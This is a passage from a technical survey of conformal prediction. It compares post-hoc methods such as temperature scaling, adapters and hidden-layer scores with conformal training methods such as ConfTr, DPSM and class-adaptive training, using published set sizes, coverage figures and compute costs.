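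The energy term can also help users detect inputs from outside the label space. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-100 on photographs of scenes. At the 90% setting, adding the energy term enlarged APS sets from 6.2 to 86.8 of the 100 labels, a clear sign to the user that something is wrong. RAPS sets grew only from 3.7 to 5.5 labels because the rank penalty still kept them short. The coverage guarantee does not apply to such images, and possibly none of the 100 labels is right.

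### What temperature scaling does to the sets

Temperature scaling keeps the labels of one input in the same order, but it changes how the scores of different inputs compare, and this can change the sets. For example, dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Disease D in the clear case drops from 0.20 to 0.07, and disease C in the unclear case drops from 0.15 to 0.08. With the probability score, D entered its set before C entered the other patient's set, but after scaling C enters first.

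Temperature scaling does not change the sets when there are two labels and the probability score is used. A label's probability is then $1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, where $d$ is its logit minus the other label's logit and $T$ is the temperature. This increases with $d$ at any temperature, so the order of all the scores stays the same, and so do the sets. With three or more labels, a label's probability depends on all the logits, and the order can change.

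*Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested the common assumption that better calibrated probabilities give smaller sets. The experiments applied six calibration methods to a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100, with 20 repetitions each. Coverage was 90% in every case. Vector scaling rescales each label's logit separately. Label smoothing and mixup, which trains on blends of two images, both require retraining.

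| Calibration method | ECE | APS set size | RAPS set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.79% | 4.91 | 2.56 |
| Temperature scaling | 3.62% | 6.69 | 3.58 |
| Platt scaling | 3.81% | 7.75 | 3.72 |
| Vector scaling | 4.06% | 7.35 | 3.85 |
| Bayesian method | 4.30% | 7.55 | 6.46 |
| Label smoothing | 4.39% | 11.9 | 9.50 |
| Mixup | 2.96% | 12.5 | 10.2 |

Every method improved calibration and made the sets larger. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 3.69% to 2.24% and raised the average APS set from 9.06 labels to 12.1. This is probably because correcting an overconfident network moves probability from the top label to the tail, so APS has to include more labels. Lowering the temperature has the opposite effect. With VGG16, APS sets shrank from about 20 labels at T = 1.3 to about 5 at T = 0.5.

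This finding does not extend to every score. For the probability score, Xi and colleagues found no clear link between calibration and set size. For SAPS on a ResNet152, Huang and colleagues found the smallest sets at T = 1.3, which also gave the lowest ECE. SAPS ignores the tail probabilities and uses the top probability as a measure of difficulty, so it makes sense that an accurate top probability helps.

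### Tuning the temperature for small sets

Since the temperature that gives the best probabilities can give poor sets, Xi and colleagues chose T for the sets directly. Their method, ConfTS, minimises the squared gap between the threshold and the score of the true label:

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y;T) = \big(\hat{q}(T) - s(x,y;T)\big)^2.$$

If the threshold is far above the true label's score, the set can include unnecessary labels, and if it is far below, the set misses the true label by a wide margin. The loss uses APS without the random term because the randomised version led to poor temperatures.

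They used 10,000 ImageNet images for tuning and calibration and 40,000 for testing. With a 90% target, the results were:

| Model | Tuned T | APS before | APS after | RAPS before | RAPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.593 | 14.09 | 7.53 | 9.61 | 5.00 |
| ResNet50 | 0.705 | 9.06 | 4.79 | 5.99 | 3.56 |
| ResNet101 | 0.793 | 6.95 | 4.33 | 4.82 | 3.29 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.517 | 14.64 | 2.32 | 6.89 | 1.80 |

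They also tuned the temperature with the loss from ConfTr, the conformal training method of *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*. For the ResNet50 with APS, this gave 8.86 labels, against 4.79 with their own loss. The difference nearly disappears with more flexible corrections: 2.57 against 2.66 for Platt scaling, and 4.56 against 4.47 for vector scaling. So the choice of loss matters most when there is only one parameter to fit, and the type of correction can matter more than the loss.

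Lowering the temperature does not always shrink the sets. For a ResNet18 at temperatures between 0.12 and 0.2, APS sets grew again and coverage exceeded the target. The computer rounds tiny tail probabilities to zero, so many labels get the same score and enter the sets together.

At very high temperatures, APS sets can shrink for a different reason. All K probabilities approach 1/K, and APS turns into the rank-only score. Every input then gets nearly the same number of labels, so set size no longer shows which inputs are hard. Average size can therefore rise with T over one range and fall over another, so the developer has to measure it on held-out data. Xi and colleagues prove that a lower temperature reduces an upper bound on the size of APS sets, but the sets themselves may not shrink.

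The tuned temperatures in the table are all below 1, which makes the probabilities sharper. This worsens the confidence calibration of an overconfident network, so the developer should not show these probabilities to users. The developer can instead use one value of T to compute the scores and another to report confidence. Xi and colleagues also warn that their method may not improve conditional coverage.

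### Small modules on a frozen model

Temperature scaling has one parameter, while a small network on top of the model can have thousands. ConfTr penalises set size while training the whole classifier. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May Be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) uses such a penalty to train only an adapter, an extra module that takes the frozen model's probabilities and returns new ones. For CIFAR-100, the adapter has two layers and about 50,000 weights, and it adds almost no computation to running the base model.

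Its training loss combines a classification loss with a smooth approximation of the set size. With APS and a 90% target, the average sets were:

| Base model and data | No adapter | Adapter with ConfTr's objective | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet100, CIFAR-10 | 5.52 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| DenseNet100, CIFAR-100 | 30.00 | 13.29 | 10.87 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 23.06 | 19.83 | 18.05 |

On graph data, where the model classifies the nodes of a network, the researchers report sets up to 34.4% smaller than those of a competing adapter at a given entropy limit. The largest gap they published for the 90% target is 32.2%. Most of the improvement over using no adapter reflects the poor starting point. With RAPS on CIFAR-10, the average set already had only 1.47 labels before any correction, and the new method reduced it to 1.29.

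The entropy limit is there because small sets came with probabilities spread over many labels. It applies to the entropy of the model's own probabilities, which ranges from zero to 6.6 bits for 100 labels. When the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 with only the classification loss, entropy fell from 6.3 to 1.1 bits while the average set grew from 17.3 to 58.6 labels.

The way APS adds up probabilities may explain why. If a model gives its top label 0.999, the sums for all the other labels lie between 0.999 and 1. A few confident mistakes push the threshold into that narrow range, which contains almost all the labels. Spreading the probability out separates the labels again. Sharpening can therefore shrink the sets of a model with a long tail but enlarge those of a model that already gives nearly all the probability to its top label. This is compatible with the finding that sharper probabilities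 give smaller sets on ImageNet, because the CIFAR models were already extremely confident, with an average entropy below 1 bit.

The new method controls the conflict by replacing the classification loss with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently, and by adjusting the temperature afterwards. Entropy still rises sharply. For the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.16 bits to 2.94, roughly that of eight equally likely labels, while the average set had only 1.09 labels. Someone who sees both the entropy and the set size would find them contradictory. The paper also gives a formal bound linking set size to entropy, but the bound contains a term proportional to K, so the evidence for the conflict comes from the experiments.

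The researchers illustrate why entropy might matter to a doctor by comparing the set {diabetes, asthma}, with probabilities of 0.4 each, to the set {diabetes, asthma, stroke}, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1. The smaller set is not obviously more useful. However, high entropy inside the adapter does little harm if people see only the set, or if the developer shows the original model's probabilities next to it.

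Unlike temperature scaling, the adapter can also reorder the labels, and this lowered accuracy. The DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.1% to 67.9%, and one graph model's fell from 92.3% to 69.2%. The developer can still take the top answer from the original model, but that answer may be missing from the prediction set.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Differentiable Conformal Prediction with General Function Classes*, describe the general problem that such methods solve. Ordinary calibration chooses the smallest sets that reach the target coverage on the calibration data, with the threshold as the only free parameter. They allow any number of parameters and replace the yes-or-no measure of coverage with a smooth loss, so that gradient descent can fit all the parameters.

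Their main tests concern regression, where a prediction set is an interval of numbers. They froze a network and refitted its last layer, which shortened the intervals on all nine datasets, by 0.6% to 31%, but conditional coverage became worse. They also got smaller label sets on ImageNet, but by learning how to weight several networks, which takes more compute to run than one frozen model.

### Hidden layers and symmetries

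An adapter on the output uses only the final probabilities, but a language model's hidden layers may contain evidence about an answer that is lost in those probabilities. *Beyond Surface Statistics* builds a score from these layers. For each sampled answer, it computes how much including the question raises the probability of the answer's words at each layer, then sums the results. The final score gives equal weight to this sum and to how often the model produced the answer.

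The gain was largest when the calibration questions came from one subject and the test questions from another. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the sets contained 1.80 answers on average across five models, compared with 2.17 for a method that uses only the outputs. The miss rate also fell, from 14.4% to 11.9%, so the smaller sets did not come from lower coverage. The conformal guarantee does not apply across subjects, and a better score cannot restore it. On medical questions from a single domain, Qwen2.5-7B's sets shrank only from 1.70 to 1.63 answers.

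This score fits no parameters, but it needs access to the hidden layers, which rules out most commercial models. It also needs 10 to 50 sampled answers per question, and the model has to process each one with and without the question. This adds a modest amount of computation for someone who already samples answers, but someone who could score four options in one pass would need many times more.

Known symmetries can also help improve a frozen model's forecasts. If a pedestrian's path is rotated by 90 degrees, the correct forecast rotates with it, but a trained network's forecast may not. *eCP* (Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas, 2026) rotates the input several times, runs the model on each copy, rotates the forecasts back and averages them. It then calibrates the averaged forecast as usual.

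For one model on the ETH dataset, this cut the radius of the region that contains the true path 95% of the time from 3.47 to 2.77 with four rotations and to 2.67 with eight. Four forward passes gave most of the benefit. Over all the datasets and both models, Bousias and colleagues report a typical reduction of about 28%, but the results for the second model varied widely. Averaging over randomly chosen rotations cut its radius by 46% on ETH but by only 4% on another dataset, and averaging over eight fixed rotations made the radius slightly larger on two of the six datasets. They tested regions of space, not sets of labels, but the same idea should carry over to a classifier, for example by averaging the probabilities for a photograph and its mirror image. This should work only if the transformation leaves the correct label unchanged, and turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9.

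### What extra data do these methods need?

The calibration examples must not be used to fit these methods or to train the base model. An adapter with 50,000 weights could memorise the labels of 1,000 calibration images, which would make the threshold far too low for new images.

The risk is much smaller for a single temperature, but it is not zero. Bai and colleagues bound the shortfall in coverage by a quantity that grows with the complexity of what the developer fits and shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration examples. To restore the exact guarantee, they keep the fitted parameters and compute a new threshold from a second set of examples.

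| Method | What the developer fits | Extra labelled data | Extra compute per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability score, APS | nothing | none | almost none |
| RAPS, SAPS | penalty weights | 20% of the calibration set in Huang and colleagues' tests | almost none |
| Temperature for small sets | one number | half of the calibration set in Xi and colleagues' tests | almost none |
| Energy-based scores | the constant β, if tuned | a small tuning set, if tuned | almost none, but needs logits |
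| Adapter | thousands of weights | a separate training set | one small network |
| Hidden-layer score | nothing, if the weights are fixed in advance | none | 10 to 50 sampled answers |
| Symmetry averaging | nothing | none | one forward pass per transformed copy |

ConfTS also requires splitting the tuning images in half. Xi and colleagues compute the threshold used in the loss from one half and the loss itself from the other. A developer without spare labeled data can reuse a temperature or penalty from a similar task, which keeps the coverage guarantee as long as the calibration examples did not influence the choice.

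Using part of a large calibration set for tuning makes coverage only slightly more variable. With a 90% target, moving 200 of 1,000 calibration examples to tuning raises the standard deviation of coverage from 0.95 to 1.06 percentage points. A hospital with 100 labelled patients that uses half of them for tuning raises it from 3.0 to 4.2 points, and would probably do better with a score that needs no tuning.

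### What a frozen model cannot supply

A good score can make up for a weaker network. With RAPS, the tuned ResNet18 returned 5.00 labels on average, fewer than the 5.99 from the untuned ResNet50, which needs more than twice the compute. But the same tuning reduces the ResNet50's average to 3.56 labels. Tuning the ResNet18 more carefully might narrow this gap, but there is a lower limit on the size of its sets.

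Once the model's output no longer reflects the difference between two labels, as with the frog and the toad earlier, no temperature, penalty or adapter can separate them. A score computed from the hidden layers may still do so if an earlier layer contains a difference that the final layer drops. Averaging over symmetries may help if the model detects the difference in a rotated copy of the input. If no layer responds to the difference in any version of the input, a method must keep both labels in the set to cover inputs of both kinds.

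## What does training for calibration or small sets cost, and what does it gain?

Training changes a model's weights, so it can recover distinctions between labels that a frozen model has lost. It requires at least one new training run and usually a search over settings. In published experiments, training for small sets often reduces set size by 20% or more compared with ordinary training. The gain over a well-chosen post-hoc score is usually much smaller, and several of the largest reported gains depend on comparisons with weak baselines.

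### Training for confidence calibration

The most direct method adds a calibration penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{cal}}.$$

The penalty $\mathcal{E}_{\text{cal}}$ estimates the gap between confidence and accuracy on the current mini-batch, the small group of examples the network processes before each weight update. The ECE is awkward to use as a training penalty because it jumps whenever a confidence crosses from one bin to the next. A smoother penalty compares the examples in pairs and gives the most weight to pairs with similar confidence. A batch of 128 images has 8,128 pairs, while running a ResNet50 on the batch takes more than 500 billion operations, so the penalty adds almost no compute to a training step.

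Most of the extra computation comes from choosing λ, the weight on the penalty, because trying six values takes six training runs. If λ is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, training favours a model that ignores its input, since such a model can have zero calibration error.

Focal loss needs no separate penalty. If p is the probability of the true label, it replaces the usual loss −ln p with

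$$-(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p.$$

With γ = 3, an example at p = 0.9 adds 0.0001 to the focal loss, compared with 0.105 under cross-entropy, and one at p = 0.5 adds 0.087 instead of 0.69. Raising a confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore barely lowers the loss, which removes much of the pressure towards overconfidence.

Better calibration does not reliably give smaller sets. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* reports set sizes for a focal loss baseline (γ = 3) at 90% coverage with the probability score. Compared with ordinary training, focal loss reduced the average ImageNet set from 5.87 labels to 5.75 but enlarged the average CIFAR-100 set from 3.41 to 4.05. This fits Xi and colleagues' earlier finding that label smoothing and mixup improved the ECE but made the sets much larger.

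Bayesian training takes more memory and computation. The common version stores a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubles the memory the weights need. A ResNet50 has about 25.6 million weights, so it grows from 102 MB to 205 MB at 32 bits per number. Each training step draws random weights from these distributions, computes the loss, and adds a term that keeps the distributions close to a starting assumption, called the prior. The developer can also add a calibration penalty. Because this penalty depends on the data and not on the prior, it may help when the prior is poor, but it adds a second setting to tune.

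Most of the extra computation comes at inference, because each sampled version of the network needs its own pass. Ten draws from a Bayesian ResNet50 take about 41 billion operations per image, 3.6 times as many as one pass through a ResNet152. In the earlier comparison at 95% coverage, the ResNet152 had sets of 3.25 labels, against 4.16 for the ResNet50. Bayesian training would have to shrink the ResNet50's sets by more than a fifth to match the ResNet152, and the model would still take more computation to run. Using only the mean weights takes one pass but loses the averaging that expresses the uncertainty.

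None of these methods guarantees coverage. A developer who needs 90% coverage still has to calibrate a threshold on held-out examples after training.

### How conformal training works

Conformal training optimises the sets themselves. ConfTr, the method from *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, imitates the whole conformal procedure on every mini-batch:

1. Split the mini-batch at random into two halves.
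2. Compute the scores of the true labels in one half, and from them a smooth version of the threshold $\hat{q}$. An ordinary sort picks out one score and ignores the rest. A smooth sort blends neighbouring scores, so a small change in any of them moves the threshold a little.
3. For each example in the other half, give every label a membership between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

$$c_y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat{q} - s(x,y))/\delta}}.$$

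4. Add up the memberships to get a smooth set size, and penalise the amount by which it exceeds one label. An optional extra term penalises a low membership for the true label.
5. Update the weights, taking into account that the threshold depends on them too.
6. After training, discard the training thresholds and run ordinary conformal calibration on examples that the model has never seen.

The constant δ controls the smoothing. For the first hospital patient from earlier, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, a threshold of 0.85 and δ = 0.05, the memberships are 1.00, 0.73, 0.14 and 0.10. They add up to 1.97, while the real set has two diseases. The penalty is 0.97, and its gradient is strongest for disease D, whose score is closest to the threshold.

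The guarantee comes entirely from the last step, so it holds even if training went badly. During training, ConfTr computes its scores from log-probabilities, because probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change with the logits and so provide very little training signal. The developer can use a different score after training.

Anthony Bellotti published a simpler method, also in 2021. It trains the model to produce small sets at the target coverage, where each set contains every label whose logit exceeds a fixed threshold of 1. Calibration after training replaces this threshold, so the sets optimised in training differ from those the user receives. In ConfTr, the threshold changes with the model during training, so if the network lowers the probabilities of true and wrong labels alike, the threshold falls too and the sets do not shrink.

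The two methods gave these average set sizes at 99% coverage:

| Dataset | Labels | Probability score: ordinary training | Bellotti's method | ConfTr | APS: ordinary training | ConfTr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 2.23 | 2.70 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 2.05 | 1.90 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST | 52 | 2.66 | 3.48 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
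| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10.63 | 10.91 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

The ConfTr columns include the optional term for the true label. Without it, ConfTr's sets on CIFAR-100 averaged 10.78 labels with the probability score, slightly more than with ordinary training.

With APS, ConfTr shrank the CIFAR-100 sets by 23%. Switching to the probability score without retraining would have shrunk them by 36%, from 16.62 labels to 10.63. On EMNIST, switching scores also gave smaller sets than retraining, and on CIFAR-10 the two matched. Retraining gave smaller sets on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. For a developer who already uses the probability score, ConfTr shrinks the sets by an average of 7% over the five datasets, and more than half of that average comes from Fashion-MNIST.

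ConfTr's gains on the CIFAR datasets may be small partly because, in those experiments, it trained only a linear layer on top of a ResNet that had already learned its features with an ordinary loss. In another experiment, which combined 18 CIFAR-10 models, a small network trained normally on the models' outputs cut the average set size from 3.10 labels to 2.40. Training that network with ConfTr cut it only slightly further, to 2.35.

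The gains can be larger at very strict coverage targets. On EMNIST, a model trained with ConfTr for 99% coverage, without the optional term, produced sets no smaller than the ordinary model's at 99%. At 99.5%, its sets averaged 3.37 labels, compared with 4.10 for the ordinary model, and at 99.9% they averaged 13.65, compared with 15.73.

### Choosing which labels appear together

Conformal training can also influence which labels appear in the same set, which is hard to do with a post-hoc score. A doctor might want to avoid sets that mix harmless and dangerous conditions, because such sets lead to unnecessary tests and worry. ConfTr allows a separate penalty for each combination of true label and wrong label.

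In one experiment, the CIFAR-100 labels were split into 35 human-made things and 65 natural ones. With ConfTr alone, 40% of the prediction sets for human-made things also contained a natural one. Penalizing this overlap reduced the share to 16%, but the average set grew from between 10 and 11 labels to 16.5, and 70% of the sets for natural things then contained something human-made.

Developers can also put more weight on the set size for particular labels. On CIFAR-10, giving one label ten times the usual weight cut the size of its sets by 20% or more for many labels, and usually increased the average set size over all labels slightly. A hospital could use this to get shorter lists for diseases that are hard to tell apart, with slightly longer lists for other diseases.

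### Why small batches make the threshold noisy

ConfTr estimates its threshold from half a mini-batch, and the variance formula for the calibration set also applies here. At a 90% coverage target, a batch of 64 provides 32 examples for the threshold, and coverage varies between batches with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. The standard deviation falls to 3.7 points with a batch of 128 and 1.9 points with a batch of 500.

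This noise does not cancel out over many batches, because set size rises faster at higher coverage. With RAPS, a ResNet50's sets had 1.8 labels at 90% coverage and 4.2 at 95%. If half of the batches produced a threshold for 85% coverage and the other half a threshold for 95%, the average would be 2.6 labels instead of 1.8, even if every set at 85% had only one label. Training would then reduce a quantity that depends mostly on the batches with loose thresholds.

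At 99% coverage on MNIST, ConfTr did not converge with batches of 100. Those batches leave 50 examples for setting the threshold, but a finite threshold at that coverage requires at least 99.

Shi, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training*, solve this by making the threshold a trainable number q. Their method, DPSM, has two levels. The lower level finds the best threshold for the current weights, and the upper level finds weights that give accurate predictions and small sets at that threshold. The lower level minimises the pinball loss, which for a true label's score s is

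$$\rho(q, s) = \max\big\{(1-\alpha)(s-q),\; \alpha(q-s)\big\}.$$

At a 90% target, each score above q contributes +0.9 to its update and each score below contributes −0.1, averaged over the batch. These contributions cancel when 90% of the scores lie below q. If 8 of the 64 scores in a batch lie above q, slightly more than the 6.4 expected, q rises by only 0.025 times its learning rate. It therefore averages over many batches, whereas ConfTr recomputes its threshold from each one.

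In practice, DPSM updates the weights and the threshold together, one small step at a time. Shi and colleagues have no proof that this converges, but on CIFAR-100 the learned threshold came very close to the true one after about 35 epochs (passes through the training data). For the first 25 epochs, the learned threshold was less accurate than ConfTr's. Their main CIFAR-100 results come from 40 epochs of training, so the threshold was accurate only for the last few epochs.

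They also prove that the error in ConfTr's size penalty is at least of order 1/s for batch size s, while DPSM's is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for n training examples. For s = 64 and the 45,000 training images of CIFAR-100, these bounds are about 0.016 and 0.005, ignoring unknown constants. The ConfTr bound assumes that s is at most $\sqrt{n}$, here 212. With a batch of 500, 1/s is 0.002, and the theory no longer shows an advantage for DPSM. A developer with enough memory for large batches may therefore gain little from DPSM.

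### Training without a threshold

Other methods avoid estimating a threshold at one coverage level. When a model's probabilities are correct, the randomised APS scores of the true labels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Bat-Sheva Einbinder and colleagues (2022) use this property in their method, CUT, which penalises the largest gap between the observed distribution of scores and an even one. In effect, CUT trains for calibration over the whole list of probabilities.

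Correia and colleagues rearrange their entropy bound into an upper bound on H(Y | X) that falls as the prediction sets get smaller. Ordinary training also minimises an upper bound on this entropy, so they replace the usual loss with a smooth version of their own bound. The version based on their simplest bound still simulates calibration on mini-batches, so its threshold has the same noise.

Smoothing causes a further error, because ConfTr's sum of memberships can differ a great deal from the number of labels in the real set. Jia, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, found a large and persistent gap between the two on CIFAR-100. They drop the threshold and the smoothing, and multiply the ordinary loss for each example by the rank R of its true label:

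$$\mathcal{L} = R(x,y) \cdot \big(-\ln \hat{p}(y \mid x)\big).$$

If the hospital's first patient has disease B, which the model ranks first with probability 0.70, the loss is 0.36. If the patient has disease C, which the model ranks fourth with probability 0.04, the ordinary loss is 3.2 and the weighted loss is 12.9. The method needs no half-batches and no smoothing constant, and computing the rank takes one comparison per label.

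Their justification has two parts. They show that the loss is an upper bound on the average rank, minus one. Every label ranked at or above the true one has at least its probability p, and all the probabilities add up to 1, so R·p is at most 1. Therefore

$$R - 1 \;\le\; R - Rp \;=\; R(1-p) \;\le\; R\,(-\ln p).$$

They also prove that the average set size is at most the average rank plus $K(1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1))$, where n is the number of calibration examples. This second bound is very loose. For 100 labels and a 90% target, it is at least 91 labels even if the model always ranks the true label first. On CIFAR-100, the loss plus one stayed close to the measured set size after about 40 epochs, which is better evidence for the method.

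The weighting may emphasize the wrong examples. At 90% coverage, the sets can miss the hardest tenth of inputs, so an example whose true label ranks 80th may not affect set size, yet the loss gives it a weight of 80. If the training data contain wrong labels, some of the largest weights will go to mislabeled examples.

### A separate penalty for each label

ConfTr applies one penalty weight to all the labels. If some labels have far more training examples than others, the common ones dominate the training, and the rare ones get large sets and poor coverage. The method in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* learns a weight $\lambda_k$ for each label k. After every epoch, it measures the average set size $d_k$ for validation examples with that label and updates the weight:

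$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \rho_k (d_k - 1)\big).$$

The target set size here is one label, and $\rho_k$ sets the speed of the adjustment. With $\rho_k = 1$, the method adds 2.2 to the weight of a label whose sets average 3.2 labels, but only 0.1 to the weight of one whose sets average 1.1. If the sets for a label stop improving, the method increases $\rho_k$. A brute-force search over five values for each of ImageNet's 1,000 weights would take $5^{1000}$ training runs.

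The experiments compare seven training losses at 90% coverage, using the probability score. They use ResNets to classify images and BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify newsgroup posts into 20 topics. In the unbalanced version of ImageNet, some labels have many more training images than others.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Newsgroups | Unbalanced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
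| Ordinary | 3.31 | 3.41 | 5.87 | 5.27 | 9.25 |
| Focal | 3.15 | 4.05 | 5.75 | 4.91 | 8.85 |
| ConfTr | 2.89 | 4.76 | 5.45 | 4.34 | 6.60 |
| CUT | 2.65 | 3.00 | 5.41 | 4.29 | 5.38 |
| Entropy bound | 2.31 | 4.12 | 5.01 | 4.36 | 7.14 |
| DPSM | 2.69 | 2.81 | 5.00 | 3.61 | 5.78 |
| Class-adaptive | 2.45 | 2.56 | 4.99 | 3.59 | 4.99 |

On balanced ImageNet, the class-adaptive method and DPSM produce sets of practically the same size. On the unbalanced version, the class-adaptive sets are 14% smaller than DPSM's and 7% smaller than CUT's, so separate weights help most on unbalanced data, which they were designed for. ConfTr and the entropy bound did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100. Training with the conformal losses always targeted 99% coverage, which is stricter than the target in the table, and some of them might do better with a 90% target.

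### How much of the gain comes from weak baselines?

Shi and colleagues report that DPSM's sets are 20.46% smaller on average than those of the best competing method, and Jia and colleagues report 21.38% for the rank-weighted loss. Both groups tested a ResNet and a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, on Caltech-101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories), and on 341 species of fungi from the iNaturalist collection. The table gives set sizes at 90% coverage with the probability score. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is from Shi and colleagues and the second from Jia and colleagues.

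| Dataset and model | Ordinary | CUT | ConfTr | DPSM | Rank-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101, ResNet | 1.57 / 1.52 | 1.64 / 1.55 | 1.52 / 1.26 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Caltech-101, DenseNet | 3.50 / 3.51 | 1.62 / 1.66 | 4.10 / 3.13 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 3.39 / 3.39 | 3.01 / 2.91 | 3.77 / 3.98 | 2.94 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 2.59 / 2.59 | 2.27 / 2.07 | 2.28 / 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.04 |
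| iNaturalist, ResNet | 99.5 / 98.7 | 73.1 / 73.2 | 76.7 / 76.3 | 70.0 | 69.1 |
| iNaturalist, DenseNet | 94.6 / 93.2 | 77.1 / 74.1 | 79.9 / 72.3 | 61.2 | 67.2 |

Caltech-101 accounts for most of both average gains, which also include results with APS. Without Caltech-101, the average gain over the best competitor falls to about 5.6% for DPSM and 6.0% for the rank-weighted loss. The Caltech-101 sets also have fewer than one label on average, so some are empty. Returning the top label in place of each empty set would raise the average to at least one label and slightly reduce the gain.

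Baseline results depend on how carefully researchers tune the baselines. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, CUT's sets averaged 2.27 labels in the DPSM paper and 2.07 in the later paper by Jia and colleagues, with the same numbers of training, calibration and test images. The later figure is smaller than DPSM's 2.17. Jia and colleagues did not compare their method with DPSM, although the two papers share several authors.

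They also trained CUT with the probability score, for which an even distribution is the wrong target. A confident and accurate model has scores close to zero, and spreading them out would make the model worse. CUT might do better with the randomised APS score.

The rank-weighted loss made the CIFAR-100 sets 21% smaller than ordinary training did on both networks, but this comparison has a similar problem. Jia and colleagues searched over softmax temperatures between 1.0 and 2.5 and settled on 1.5 and 1.8 for these networks. Their results for ordinary training on CIFAR-100 are identical to those in the DPSM paper, down to the standard deviations, and that paper's search did not include a temperature. The ordinary models therefore probably did not have a tuned temperature, and some of the 21% may come from the temperature, which a developer can tune without retraining.

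The gains from training look even smaller next to post-hoc results. In the experiments by Xi and colleagues, a ResNet50 with ordinary training and RAPS produced sets averaging 2.56 labels on CIFAR-100 at 90% coverage, the same size that the class-adaptive method reached after training with a conformal loss.

On ImageNet, the difference goes the other way and is much larger. Without retraining, a ResNet50 with the probability score gave 1.5 labels at 90% coverage in one experiment, and Akhavan Attar and colleagues got 1.60 labels from a ResNet50 with APS. The class-adaptive comparison also starts from a pretrained ResNet50, but its best method gave 4.99 labels and ordinary training gave 5.87. The researchers reinitialised the last layer and trained it again, which probably left every model worse than the original. Different data splits are unlikely to explain a threefold gap. The experiment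 shows that a conformal loss is better than the ordinary loss for retraining that layer, but not retraining it would have been better still.

The CIFAR-10 baseline looks weak as well. The ordinary model's sets average 3.31 labels at 90% coverage, while the ordinary model's sets in the 2021 ConfTr experiments averaged 2.93 at 99%. Lowering the coverage target can only shrink a given model's sets, so the newer baseline must be a weaker model.

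Training for small sets can still help. On iNaturalist, the rank-weighted loss made prediction sets 28% to 30% smaller than ordinary training did. That dataset has only about 45 training images per label, so ordinary training leaves a lot of room for improvement. But the smaller sets still contain about 70 of the 341 species, too many for most purposes.

### Compute, model size and side effects

The compared methods used different amounts of compute because their searches over settings differed in size. A single training step takes about the same compute with any of these losses, because the extra sorting and membership calculations add little compared with the network. The settings listed by Shi and colleagues give 180 combinations for ordinary training, 1,080 for a method that also has a penalty weight, and 8,640 for DPSM, which adds a learning rate for the threshold. Few developers would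 try them all, but a method with more settings has more chances to find a good result.

The class-adaptive method reduces this search by learning its penalty weights. It has 108 combinations of settings, compared with 648 for ConfTr in the same experiments. But it needs validation examples to update the weights, and the developer cannot reuse these for calibration. Post-hoc methods can need less new data. Heiss and colleagues fit their two-number correction on the same validation set they had already used to choose their models, and only the conformal step afterwards needs unseen examples.

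The newest network in these conformal training experiments is BERT. On a film-review dataset with five sentiment labels, BERT's sets had an average of 3.88 labels after ordinary training, 2.52 with CUT and 2.39 with the rank-weighted loss. Averaged over four scores, the rank-weighted loss beat the best competitor by 3.9%. None of these papers trains a language model of current size, for which one run takes far more compute and a search over hundreds of settings is infeasible. A strong modern classifier may also have little to gain, since its sets at 90% coverage often contain close to one label.

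Training for small sets can reduce the accuracy of a network's top answer. Networks trained from scratch with ConfTr produced smaller sets than those trained the ordinary way, but their top-answer accuracy could be 2% to 6% lower. A developer who shows users a single answer as well as a set may therefore need to keep two models. With the class-adaptive method, the top answer was about as accurate as with competing methods, or more accurate.

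Coverage for individual labels seems to improve slightly, but the measure is noisy. The class-adaptive experiments report the average gap between each label's coverage and 90%. On ImageNet, this gap fell from 6.9 percentage points with ordinary training to 6.2 with the class-adaptive method. The test set has only 25 images per label, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 4.9 points even if every label's true coverage were exactly 90%. On CIFAR-100, DPSM's gap was 3.7 points, close to the 3.3 or so that chance would produce with 50 test images per label, and smaller than the class-adaptive method's 4.2.

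### When does retraining pay for itself?

Retraining has a fixed cost, but its savings grow with the number of queries. If it costs F and saves v per query, it pays for itself after F/v queries. For example, suppose $5,000 of retraining makes the sets from the earlier small model, which costs 0.1 cents per query, as good as those from the large model, which costs 1 cent. Using the small model then saves 0.9 cents per query, so the developer recovers the $5,000 after about 556,000 queries.

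The same $5,000 takes longer to recover if retraining only makes the prediction sets smaller. The table assumes either a person who spends one second on each label, at $30 an hour, or an automatic lookup that costs 0.01 cents per label.

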